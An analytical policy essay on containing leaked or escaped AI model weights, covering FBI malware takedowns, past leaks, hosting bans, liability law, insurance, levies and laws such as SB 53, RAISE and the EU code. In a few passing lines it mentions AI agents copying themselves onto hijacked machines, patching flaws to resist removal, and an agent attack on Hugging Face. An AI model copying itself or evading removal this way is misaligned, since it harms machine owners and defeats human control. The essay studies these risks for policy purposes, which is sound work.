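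The FBI used this rule in April 2021, after hackers had broken into Microsoft email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Many owners had removed theirs, but hundreds had not. With a warrant from a federal court in Texas, the FBI sent each remaining web shell a command that made the server delete the shell. The agents did not repair the flaw the hackers had used or look for other malware. They told many owners only afterwards.

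The second operation, announced in January 2025, targeted a version of PlugX, a spying program that American prosecutors attribute to hackers working for the Chinese government. The French security company Sekoia had taken over the internet address that infected machines contacted for instructions, and found that the program would delete itself on command. The FBI obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025 and removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The warrants did not cover machines abroad, and infected USB sticks could start the infection again.

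Both operations depended on the malware's design, which let agents find the infected machines and remove the program with a command. Hardly any owner wanted to keep it. A weights file sends no network traffic and has no command that makes it delete itself. A computer whose owner deliberately downloaded a banned model is also not "damaged" in the sense of Rule 41, so the FBI would need an ordinary warrant for it.

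The method fits better if an AI agent has copied itself onto hijacked machines, as in Palisade's experiments, because the owners of those machines are victims and would presumably welcome the help. Investigators would still need a way to find the copies and a command that worked on them, and an agent that can find new flaws might also fix the one the FBI was using.

### What happened when weights got out

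Nobody is known to have successfully recalled a leaked model. The first prominent leak was in October 2022, when hackers stole an image model from the company NovelAI. Hobbyists soon blended it into their own models, so even a search that found every exact copy would have missed those blended versions.

Meta's LLaMA followed in March 2023, when an anonymous user posted a BitTorrent link to the files, about 220 gigabytes, on the message board 4chan. Somebody then proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to Hugging Face and GitHub, and GitHub removed a popular program that fetched the files. The requests had no effect on the copies shared through BitTorrent. Their legal basis was also uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, which are numbers that no person wrote. In July 2023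 Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Copies of the original were still easy to download more than two years after the leak.

In January 2024 a compressed model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a watermarked copy of an old Mistral model. The watermark may have helped Mistral identify the source. Mensch did not demand the model's removal and jokingly suggested that the person who posted it might credit Mistral. Miqu was still available more than a year later, but Mistral made no serious attempt to remove it, so the case is weak evidence of what a determined company could achieve.

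In the most recent case, Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone had misused its internal credentials. The company at first saw no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). It revised this on 9 November, confirming that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). In a second breach, on 24 October, intruders used an outside cloud provider to reach the company's development machines (Greig, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, 2026).

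There is no public sign that anyone has shared the incomplete models, and they may be of little use. The delay matters more, because the company took 34 days to establish and announce that model files were affected, and in the weekly doubling example one copy becomes about 29 in that time. A 24-hour reporting rule would have produced an early warning of a break-in, but not a statement that weights were at risk.

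No one has reported a leak of model weights in the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reproduces the company's statement, mentions access to some internal datasets and several credentials.

### Refusing to host a banned model

Officials who cannot delete every copy of a model may still be able to make the copies inconvenient to get and use. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that people who want a banned model would have to get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. In MacCarthy's view, a ban would push the model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, and ordinary companies and users would not bother to look for it there. MacCarthy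 also quotes an opposing view from the journalist Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans.

Peng is right about deletion, but MacCarthy's argument does not require every copy to disappear. He compares such a ban to laws against guns and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some criminals evade them. His argument is weakest where he assumes that a determined user needs a large platform. Mistral itself released Mixtral over BitTorrent, as NTIA notes, so users could get the model without one.

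Volunteers are also preparing for removals. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* describes a service that mirrors open models so that they outlast any one host. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive that gives extra credit for preserving a model when only one member has a copy. These archives are still fragile. Pirate Face's front page showed only a handful of people sharing each listed model, so downloads could be slow, or could fail if those people left. A model that survives this way can be much harder to obtain than it was on Hugging Face.

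Hosts have made only limited use of their power so far. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed a derivative of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its maker had promoted for cyberattacks, but similar models stayed up, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July the site had more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on the site and found that seven would undress a woman in response to a plain request. This evidence of weak enforcement comes from a host under little legal pressure, so it does not show how well a legal duty would work.

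A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so anybody could evade a blocklist of hashes in seconds. Comparing the weights would be more robust, because further training usually leaves most of them close to their old values. The host would need a reference copy of the banned model, which somebody would have to guard.

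Refusing to host a banned model works best against casual misuse. Suppose 100,000 people want the model and 100 of them intend serious harm. If hosts' refusal stops 95% of the harmless users but only half of the dangerous ones, about 5,000 harmless users and 50 dangerous ones can still get it. If each dangerous user has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 63% to 39%, which could easily justify the ban. But if the model's worst likely use is fraud, the ban could do more harm than good, because nearly all the harmless users would lose access.

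Lawful uses of open-weight models include defence. Hugging Face analysed the July attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines so that no attacker data or stolen credentials left its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). By August, the United States was debating whether to ban open-weight models (Udinmwen, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A ban limited to models that failed a test for specific dangers would leave most such tools available.

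### Refusing to run it

Denying access to computing power can hinder people who already have the file. It is the most promising of these measures for the largest models, because a thief with a copy of Kimi K3 still needs dozens of accelerators to run it. It does not stop anyone from running a small model on a laptop.

Even for large models, a chip rental company does not normally inspect its customers' files, and many customers would object if it did. It could monitor signs such as memory use, but a banned model and a lawful one of the same size would look alike. A reliable check would need either the approved installations that Gomes proposes or a rule that customers declare which large model they are running and submit to audits.

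Criminals can also use somebody else's account. Greig reports that Google's security researchers have seen a wave of "LLMJacking", in which thieves take over a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Fraudulent charges have exceeded $100,000 in a day. An identity check would not reveal the thief because the account belongs to a legitimate customer, so the theft could go undetected until the customer notices the charges. Providers could limit the damage by requiring fresh approval when an account suddenly tries to rent dozens of chips.

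The hardware barrier also falls over time as chips improve and programmers find ways to run large models on less hardware. Someone who cannot run a stolen model today can keep the file and try again in a few years. Denying computing power therefore gives the likely targets some time to prepare, but officials would have to maintain the restriction for as long as the model remained dangerous.

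## Can whoever let the first copy out be made to pay?

Even if nobody can remove the escaped copies, victims may be able to recover money from whoever let the first one out. For example, in 2011 the German company Bayer agreed to pay US rice farmers up to $750 million because traces of a genetically modified rice it had never sold had turned up in the country's food supply.

Aventis, whose crop business Bayer later bought, began testing the rice in Puerto Rico in December 1998, according to farmdoc, a University of Illinois site on farm economics. It ran more trials in four southern states but never sought permission to sell the variety. The US Department of Agriculture announced the contamination in August 2006. Foreign buyers rejected American rice, prices fell, and farmers filed the first lawsuit the next month. The combined federal case eventually involved more than 11,000 farmers, mills,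 dealers and traders, according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Pays $750 Million to Settle Rice Contamination Cases* (2011).

Bayer settled with rice farmers even though nobody ever established how the genetically engineered rice got out. Government investigators spent more than 8,500 staff hours and visited more than 45 sites, according to *USDA Concludes Genetically Engineered Rice Investigation*. After 14 months they could neither explain the contamination nor say who was to blame, Weiss (2007) reported in *Probe Into Tainted Rice Ends*. Juries found for the farmers anyway. One awarded six Arkansas farmers $940,000 and another gave a single farmer more than $1 million (Insurance Journal's *$750M Settlement Reached with U.S. Farmers over Genetically Modified Rice* (2011)). Bayer had not won any of the test trials when it settled, according to farmdoc daily (2011). It could withdraw from the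 settlement unless growers of 85% of the acreage joined, and Bayer CropScience later announced that enough had. The company still denied negligence, DW (2011) reported.

The inserted DNA showed whose rice it was, so the farmers did not need to know how it had escaped. Bayer could afford to pay, and the farmers could work out their losses from prices and harvests. Seed companies had withdrawn the contaminated varieties, so the damage had largely stopped growing by the time juries heard the cases. A developer whose weights leaked might be just as rich and as easy to identify. But the harm could still be growing at trial, and victims would find it much harder to trace that harm to the leak.

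### Tracing the harm to a model

A developer can recognise a leaked copy of its model by comparing the copy with its own file. It is much harder to show that a criminal used that model rather than a similar one. Companies that run models on their own servers keep logs of what customers ask, but nobody keeps such logs for a published model.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish. Suppose that serving a model from the company's own computers would cause $100 million of expected harm and publishing it would cause $200 million, but victims could prove the source 80% of the time for the served model and only 10% for the published one. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $80 million if it served the model and $20 million if it published it. Negligence law has the same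 weakness, though a developer that chose the riskier method without a good reason would be more likely to lose when a victim did trace the harm.

American courts sometimes relax the rules of proof when those rules would keep a whole class of deserving victims from recovering damages. In 1980 California's highest court did this in a case about DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. The daughters could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. A court could similarly divide the damages from an AI-assisted attack among developers by their share of downloads. But DES pills all had the same formula, while models differ greatly in what they can help a criminal do, so the developer of a popular, harmless model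 would pay for harm done with an obscure, dangerous one.

Harm is harder to trace when AI agents cause it themselves. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who asks an AI agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and consults models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the change.

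Arbel and colleagues distinguish between linking an action to a responsible human and telling one AI agent from another. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents and owned by identifiable people, that could hold money and be sued. Its actions would have legal effect only if they carried its digital certificate. This would help with agents that sign contracts or open bank accounts, but it would do little about a stolen model on a hijacked machine, because the model can attack a hospital without a certificate.

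Invasive species present the same difficulty, and fewer of the people and companies that may have introduced them are still alive or in business. In *From Zebra Mussels to Coqui Frogs*, Shannon proposes that Hawaii bring public nuisance suits against people who introduce invasive species. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares. In most American states, private citizens can sue over one only if they have suffered a different kind of harm from everyone else. Hawaii's courts have relaxed that rule, so residents could sue as well as the state. Shannon argues that even an accidental introduction can be unreasonable, and that the threat of lawsuits would encourage shippers and plant nurseries to prevent invasions. Hawaii spent $7.6 million on invasive species in 2000, when experts thought it needed $50 million.

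Public nuisance law makes it easier to find a claimant, but the claimant still needs someone to sue. Hawaii has no obvious defendant for the coqui, a very loud frog from Puerto Rico, because it probably arrived in nursery plants and nobody knows whose they were. A state hit by a wave of AI-assisted attacks could try suing the developer of a published model for public nuisance. It would know whom to sue, but it would still have to connect the model with the attacks. The usual remedy, an order to remove the nuisance, would be useless against a developer that no longer controlled the copies.

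### When the keeper of a wild animal stops being liable

Under the common law, a person who keeps a tiger is strictly liable for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage. The second Restatement of Torts, which sets out the American rule, makes an exception when an escaped animal has returned to its natural state as a wild animal native to the area. Someone who loses a captured fox in fox country therefore does not stay strictly liable for what it does, since one more fox adds little to the neighbours' risk. The exception would not cover a Burmese python loose in Florida, because the species is not native there.

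English law is stricter. Under the Animals Act 1971, the last keeper of an escaped animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes over. A thief who steals a tiger becomes a keeper, but the owner also remains liable because the theft doesn't end ownership. A keeper is probably not strictly liable for offspring born in the wild, because nobody has owned or possessed them, even though a breeding population may do nearly all the damage.

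A legislature could write a similar rule for weights. The developer would stay liable after a leak, but only until models of similar ability were freely available, since the leaked model would then be one of many like it. If open models really trail closed ones by about four months, the period of liability might be short enough for an insurer to cover. The rule would have to treat every copy and derivative as the original model, or the developer's liability would end as soon as somebody copied the file.

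AI agents without owners pose a related problem. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, says that someone bitten by a pet dog can sue its owner, but someone bitten by a wolf has no one to sue. He expects some agents to end up without an owner, because thousands of them may report to one another with no person at the top. He suggests that websites such as those of banks admit only agents that identify their owner, as a dog's collar does.

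### Penalties that bore no relation to the damage

In June 1952 Paul-Félix Armand-Delille, a retired French doctor, injected two rabbits with myxoma virus to get rid of the rabbits on his walled estate west of Paris. He had obtained the virus, which causes the lethal rabbit disease myxomatosis, from a Swiss laboratory. It soon spread beyond the estate, and by one common estimate it had killed 45% of France's wild rabbits within about a year. It reached Britain in 1953. Hunters and rabbit breeders were furious, but many farmers and foresters were delighted.

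In 1955 a French court fined Paul-Félix Armand-Delille 5,000 francs, or about $14, for releasing the myxoma virus, which killed rabbits across western Europe. The following year he received a gold medal for his services to farming and forestry. No private person could have paid for the losses of every hunter and rabbit breeder in western Europe, and a court that tried to total the damage would have had to decide whether to subtract what farmers gained from having fewer rabbits. The same question would arise for a published model that helped some criminals and a far larger number of honest users.

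In 2003, wind carried seed out of an Oregon field where the American lawn company Scotts was testing creeping bentgrass for golf courses. Scotts had developed the grass with Monsanto to survive the weedkiller glyphosate. Government scientists later detected its pollen up to 13 miles away. In 2007 the US Department of Agriculture fined Scotts $500,000, the most it could. In 2010 the grass turned up along irrigation ditches in another part of Oregon and in Idaho. Scotts agreed in 2015 not to sell it and to help control it for a time. The department stopped regulating the grass in 2017, though farmers still had to deal with it.

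A fixed fine is easy to impose because nobody has to prove how much harm was done, but it gives a company no reason to limit the spread after the penalty is paid. The 2015 agreement was more useful because Scotts had to do some of the work of limiting the spread. These cases leave out escapes that nobody notices. The US Congress's audit office knew of six unauthorised releases of modified crops into food, animal feed or crops grown for either, but reported that the number of releases into the environment was unknown (GAO 2008).

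### People who alter or steal the weights

Suppose a university obtains a model from its developer, carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient dies. Ramakrishnan thinks the university should be liable, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to distrust the university. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer cannot foresee or insure against everything other people might do to it. For similar reasons, courts have refused to hold the maker of a sound component liable for a defective machine somebody else built with it.

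This argument is weaker when the alteration is predictable, as the removal of safeguards from an open model now is. Ramakrishnan rejects the view of some in the industry that developers should owe nothing for misuse, but would let courts limit their duty case by case. A developer should not have to pay because its model taught programming so well that a novice learned to rob a digital wallet. The case is stronger against a developer that released a model able to help design a new pathogen, because the developer could foresee a catastrophe and had to justify taking the risk.

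When model weights are stolen, ordinary negligence law may work better than product liability, which generally applies only to those who sell or distribute a product. A developer that loses its weights to a dishonest employee has done neither, but negligence law doesn't require either. Ramakrishnan cites a case over the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed Robert Stevens, a photo editor in Florida. His widow argued that a US government laboratory had let somebody steal the bacteria. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory holding such material owes the public a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. The government later settled for $2.5 million without admitting fault.

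The anthrax case is probably the best precedent for stolen weights, because the thief's crime did not automatically end the laboratory's responsibility. But the victim must still prove poor security, so a careful developer would owe nothing.

### Free software and the new European rules

Many open-weight developers give their models away. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, calls the assumption that this protects them from lawsuits a revival of charitable immunity, an old and discredited doctrine that shielded charities that injured people. A charity that runs an ambulance has to drive it carefully, however much good it does. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, makes a similar comparison to food and blood. At common law, good intentions did not protect donors of tainted food, although legislatures have since given donors some protection. A 1996 federal statute, for instance,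 protects people who donate food to charities unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm.

A legislature could give open developers the same protection, which would encourage useful releases while keeping developers liable for recklessness. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that restrictive reforms could discourage open development, and notes that lawmakers in several US states have tried to extend developers' liability for what others do with their models. That concern is reasonable for small projects but less persuasive for a large company that publishes a model to win customers for its other products.

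The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Anyone injured by a defective product can recover compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. Victims can also claim for damage to private property and for lost personal data, but companies cannot claim at all. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove a defect or its effects, a court may presume them on less evidence.

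The directive deals with most of the obstacles to suing over weights, though often in the developer's favour.

| Obstacle | Rule in the directive | Likely effect for weights |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gave the model away | No liability for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity | Protects volunteers, but probably not a company that publishes to promote its business |
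| Somebody altered the model | Whoever substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control counts as its manufacturer | Points victims to the person who stripped the safeguards, who may be anonymous |
| A criminal was also to blame | A third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect contributed | Helps victims, if a willingness to assist criminals counts as a defect |
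| A thief took the weights | No liability if the maker never placed the product on the market | Excludes most leaks of unreleased models |
| The harm came late | The right to claim normally expires after 10 years, or 25 for injuries slow to appear | Long enough for most misuse of a model |

Developers can also defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defence may matter a great deal for abilities that people find only after publication. The directive will therefore probably help somebody harmed by a faulty medical chatbot much more than somebody harmed by a criminal with a stolen model.

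### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released a program called NotPetya, mainly to damage Ukraine. A case study by Kerttunen and Hemmelskamp for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents describes how it spread. The attackers had secretly gained control of the update system for M.E.Doc, one of two tax programs approved for companies that worked with the Ukrainian government. Firms that installed an update received NotPetya with it. It then spread inside their networks through the stolen American exploit that WannaCry had used six weeks earlier, and with passwords it found in the memory of infected machines.

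NotPetya reached companies that had never used M.E.Doc through private connections between their networks and infected ones. Unlike WannaCry, it did not search the wider internet for victims. Its purpose was destruction. It displayed a ransom demand, but apparently no key could restore the files. It hit banks, airports and power companies in Ukraine, then the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck, the food company Mondelēz and even Rosneft, Russia's largest oil producer. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

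The people responsible paid none of the companies' losses. The United States charged six Russian intelligence officers in 2020 and, like the European Union, imposed sanctions, but Russia has not handed anyone over. The companies had to seek compensation from their insurers or from one another.

Merck lost about 10,000 machines in the first 90 seconds of the cyberattack and more than 40,000 in all. The company put its losses at $1.4 billion and claimed on property policies that covered "all risks". Several insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021 and an appeals court agreed in 2023, reasoning that the exclusion applied to military action, not to a cyberattack on a company far from any fighting. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due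 to hear the case. Mondelēz had settled a similar dispute in 2022.

Merck won because the wording was old, and insurers have since changed it. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members that from 31 March 2023 their cyber policies must exclude certain state-backed attacks, including any that seriously impair a country's ability to function. If a government stole a model's weights and used them in such an attack, a victim with one of these policies could have no cover.

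Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, sued its dictation software supplier, Nuance, after NotPetya spread to the hospitals' computers through a private connection between the two companies. The hospitals argued that Nuance should have secured its network better. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2020, holding that any obligation Nuance had to the hospitals came from their contract and not from a general duty of care. In 2024 Heritage Valley paid the US health department $950,000 to settle an investigation into its own security.

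That decision leaves strangers with little protection, since they have no contract. In *More Is Different*, Heverly considers a similar question about attacks in which criminals use thousands of hijacked computers to overwhelm a website. As with worms, victims can rarely recover anything from the criminals, so they may want to sue the computers' owners. Heverly would give large operators a duty to secure their machines. People with little computing power would be liable only if their machines played a significant part in the damage, and courts would have more freedom in deciding cases against owners in between.

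This seems a sensible rule for AI agents that copy themselves onto other people's hardware. A company with a thousand accelerators could do far more to stop them than a family with an infected TV box. It could also do far more damage by neglecting its security, and it would have enough money to be worth suing.

### Losses that come all at once

Insurance works well when losses are independent. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. An insurer that covers them all expects to pay $100 million a year. If it holds $200 million, independent losses will exceed its funds less than once in 500 years.

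Now suppose that the companies all use the same software, and that one worm has a 1% chance each year of hitting every one of them. The insurer's average payout is still $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other, fifty times what it holds. Selling more policies makes this worse, because the same worm would hit the new customers too. The insurer can pass some of the risk to other insurers or to investors, but they will charge for the chance of losing everything at once.

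Misuse of weights could cause both steady losses and sudden, widespread ones. Thousands of criminals who each use a model for ordinary fraud would cause fairly steady losses that insurers could learn to price. If someone used a model to exploit a flaw in widely used software or to start a pandemic, nearly every policyholder would suffer losses in the same month. Private insurance is likely to cover only a small first layer of such losses.

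### Damage larger than the company

A company's assets limit what it can pay, much as the legal cap does for reactors. A company that would be bankrupt after a $5 billion loss has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $50 billion or $500 billion. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion choosing among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage.

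| Programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The last two columns add the cost of the programme to the expected damage, which for the developer can never exceed $5 billion. The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better because a careful developer can escape liability altogether. That is true if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, since the developer would then pay $50 million instead of $60 million. But if the court insisted on the comprehensive programme,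 the developer would save money by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

A strictly liable developer with more than $37.5 billion in assets would instead choose the comprehensive programme, even though the possible damage was over five times that amount. Liability can therefore work fairly well for the richest companies even if they could not pay for the whole loss. It works badly for a small laboratory that publishes a powerful model, and may not work at all for one that has closed by the time the harm appears.

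Lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. A test that reveals a risk may later help a victim prove that the company knew of it, and that knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that courts should develop negligence law for AI, but governments also need to check whether developers investigate risks properly before release.

### Paying in advance

*Paying for Protection from Invasive Species*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that insurance, deposits, fines and criminal penalties come too late for invasions, because the culprit has often gone by the time anyone notices the damage. It instead proposes small fees on the activities that bring species in, paid by importers of live plants and animals, travellers from other continents, and operators of cargo ships and aircraft. The money would go into a separate fund for inspection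 and rapid response.

The essay estimated that the United States needed another $200 million a year. That was about 0.025% of the value of the trade and travel involved, too little to discourage either. California already charged each arriving ship $200 under its ballast-water programme, which raised about $1.6 million a year. A congressional study had found that each dollar spent on early action avoided an average of $17 in later costs.

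A levy suits weights in that it needs no proof of who leaked what, and the money is available on the first day of an emergency. Large American technology companies were on course to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI, according to a Bloomberg report that Ramakrishnan cites. A levy at the same rate would raise about $175 million a year. That could pay for a response office, security updates for hospitals and help for hosting sites that remove stolen files, but not for the damage from a pandemic. A careful company would pay the same rate as a careless one, so the levy would not improve security unless the rate depended on inspections.

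A deposit gives a developer a more direct reason to be careful. The developer would pay it before publishing a model and get it back if no serious harm followed. Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed such deposits for environmental risks in 1990, and mining companies commonly post bonds to pay for restoring the land. The money stays available even if the company fails. The government might have to hold a deposit for an invasive species for decades, but it could return most of a deposit for weights once comparable models were freely available, perhaps within a year or two. The main drawback is that small developers might be unable to raise the deposit even for a safe model, so a government would have to require it only for models that failed a danger test.

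Pooled funds can also encourage people to report an escape. Under an agreement that began in 2005, Australian governments and farming industries decide in advance how to share the cost of eradicating a new plant pest. Governments pay everything for pests that mainly threaten the public, and as little as 20% for those that mainly threaten one industry. Farmers can receive compensation for crops that officials destroy, so they have less reason to hide an infestation. A fund for weights could similarly pay the initial costs of responding to a leak, but only if the holder reported it within 24 hours. The fund could then recover the money from the holder if its security had been poor.

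## Can strict rules work if one holder or country is lax?

Liability rules and industry funds can make the holders they cover more careful, but anyone who wants dangerous weights can get them from a single careless holder. Economists who study invasive species know the same problem, since a country can inspect every shipment at its border and still get a pest from a neighbour that inspects none.

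### The lowest stretch of the sea wall

Perrings, Williamson and colleagues (2002), in *Biological invasion risks and the public good*, argue that invasions have mainly economic causes, because introductions have risen while the controls on them have weakened. Protection against invasions is a public good, so everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. It is an unusual public good because the least effective provider sets the level of protection for everybody. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this in 1983 with a low island where each resident builds one stretch of the sea wall. The sea floods the whole island over the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch doesn't help.

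Model weights follow a milder version of this rule. Suppose ten companies hold models of similar ability, each with its own yearly probability *p* of a leak. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀).

| Yearly risk at each company | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| All ten at 1% | 9.6% |
| Nine perfect, one at 1% | 1.0% |
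| Nine at 1%, one at 20% | 26.9% |
| Nine perfect, one at 20% | 20.0% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 10% | 17.8% |

If ten companies each have a 1% risk, perfect security at nine of them is still worthwhile because it cuts the total risk from 9.6% to 1%. But if one of the ten is lax and has a 20% risk, halving that company's risk helps more than perfecting security at the other nine. The first lowers the total from 26.9% to 17.8%, and the second lowers it to 20%.

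*Introductions of Invasive Species* (Burnett 2006) calls this kind of public good a "weaker link", meaning that effort above the lowest level still helps, but by less and less. The example may overstate the benefit of that extra effort, because a determined thief who fails at nine companies will try the tenth. Better security at the nine could therefore raise the risk at the tenth.

One response is to help whoever is furthest behind. Current Conservation's *The Economics of Invasives* argues that everyone is more exposed when poor countries are less able to deal with fast-spreading species, so rich countries have a selfish reason to pay for inspections abroad. Similarly, a large AI developer might gain more from paying for a contractor's security than from adding to its own, or it could stop giving the contractor its weights. Money alone may not be enough, a point made in the title of *Monitoring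 and Enforcement Must Back Any Policy Incentive*, a published reply to Perrings and colleagues. People also adjust to rules, as *Stepping stones for biological invasion* assumes in its model of mussels spreading across the western United States. If one country becomes strict, careless developers may move to another.

### One standard for every ship

Ships take on ballast water to stay stable when they carry little cargo, and later discharge it in another port with whatever is living in it. Governments adopted the Ballast Water Management Convention in 2004 to set the same limits for all ships. Discharged water must contain fewer than ten living organisms of 50 micrometres or more per cubic metre, and fewer than ten between 10 and 50 micrometres per millilitre. The convention also limits cholera bacteria and two other kinds of bacteria. Most ships comply by filtering the water and then treating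 it with ultraviolet light or chlorine.

Shipowners can register a vessel in almost any country, and some registries check very little, so the convention lets officials inspect foreign ships in port. They can check a ship's certificate and ballast records, sample the water, and stop a ship that fails from discharging. Members must also treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than other ships. An owner gains little by registering a ship in a non-member country if the ship still visits members' ports.

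The convention took effect in September 2017, 13 years after its adoption. It first needed at least 30 member countries with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage between them, and it reached that share only when Finland joined in September 2016. Some existing ships had until September 2024 to meet the limits. If open AI models trail closed ones by four months, as Mozilla estimates, open developers could catch up nearly forty times in 13 years.

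The best evidence that ballast rules work comes from an older, simpler requirement. Between 2006 and 2008, Canada and the United States began requiring ocean-going ships bound for the Great Lakes to flush even their nearly empty tanks with seawater, which kills most freshwater species. Inspectors can check every ship because they all enter through the St Lawrence Seaway. The ecologists Anthony Ricciardi and Hugh MacIsaac reported in 2022 that the rate of new invasions had fallen by 85%. Early results are weaker for the treatment systems that ships use to meet the global limits. When Canadian scientists sampled 29 ships with such systems in 2017 and 2018, roughly half still exceeded the limit for larger organisms.

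A strict country cannot inspect weights at a harbour, but it may control access to some of the chips, data centres and customers that developers need. It can also require developers based elsewhere to meet its conditions before selling in its market, as the European Union's AI Act already does. Such conditions have less effect on a developer that gives its weights away and does not need that market.

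### What AI law now requires of those who hold weights

Lawmakers have begun to write rules for the companies that train the most capable models, but few of these rules would require a company to report a theft of weights before somebody is hurt.

| Rule | Who is covered | Must they report stolen weights? | To whom, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
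| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operated in New York | Only if the theft results in death or bodily injury | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it and have models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 calculations | Yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office, within five days |
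| White House Accord | Six companies | No | No deadline |

Both state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA's database of AI laws, applies this deadline only to a "critical safety incident", which includes a theft of weights only if the theft has injured or killed someone. If a model that could help make a pandemic virus were stolen, the company apparently wouldn't have to report the theft until people fell ill.

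New York's law originally went further than California's. According to The National Law Review, the version the governor signed in December 2025 covered the theft, accidental release or escape of weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead uses California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

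Some of the holders most likely to be lax fall outside both laws. Both cover whoever trained a model, so a cloud company or contractor that only stores a copy has no duty to report. Fireworks AI, whose October breach affected customers' incomplete models, was in roughly that position. New York also exempts universities doing academic research, and although smaller developers must report, its fines for failing to do so apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California does more to expose a company that hides a leak because, as Morrison Foerster notes, it protects employees who report problems and New York's Act does not.

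Large developers in both states must publish a description of how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders or outsiders, but neither state sets a minimum level of security. The ballast convention, by contrast, requires shipowners to clean their water to a set standard.

The European Union comes closer to a common standard. Its AI Act requires developers to adequately protect models with systemic risk and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signatories agree to guard their weights against insiders and outside attackers other than governments. They encrypt the weights, limit which staff can access them, and keep a register of every device and place where they are stored. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused and must show another way that it complies with the Act.

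The code's security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption is reasonable, because stealing the weaker model would add little danger. But the exemption also means that a developer anywhere in the world can end a European security commitment by releasing the weights of a more capable model.

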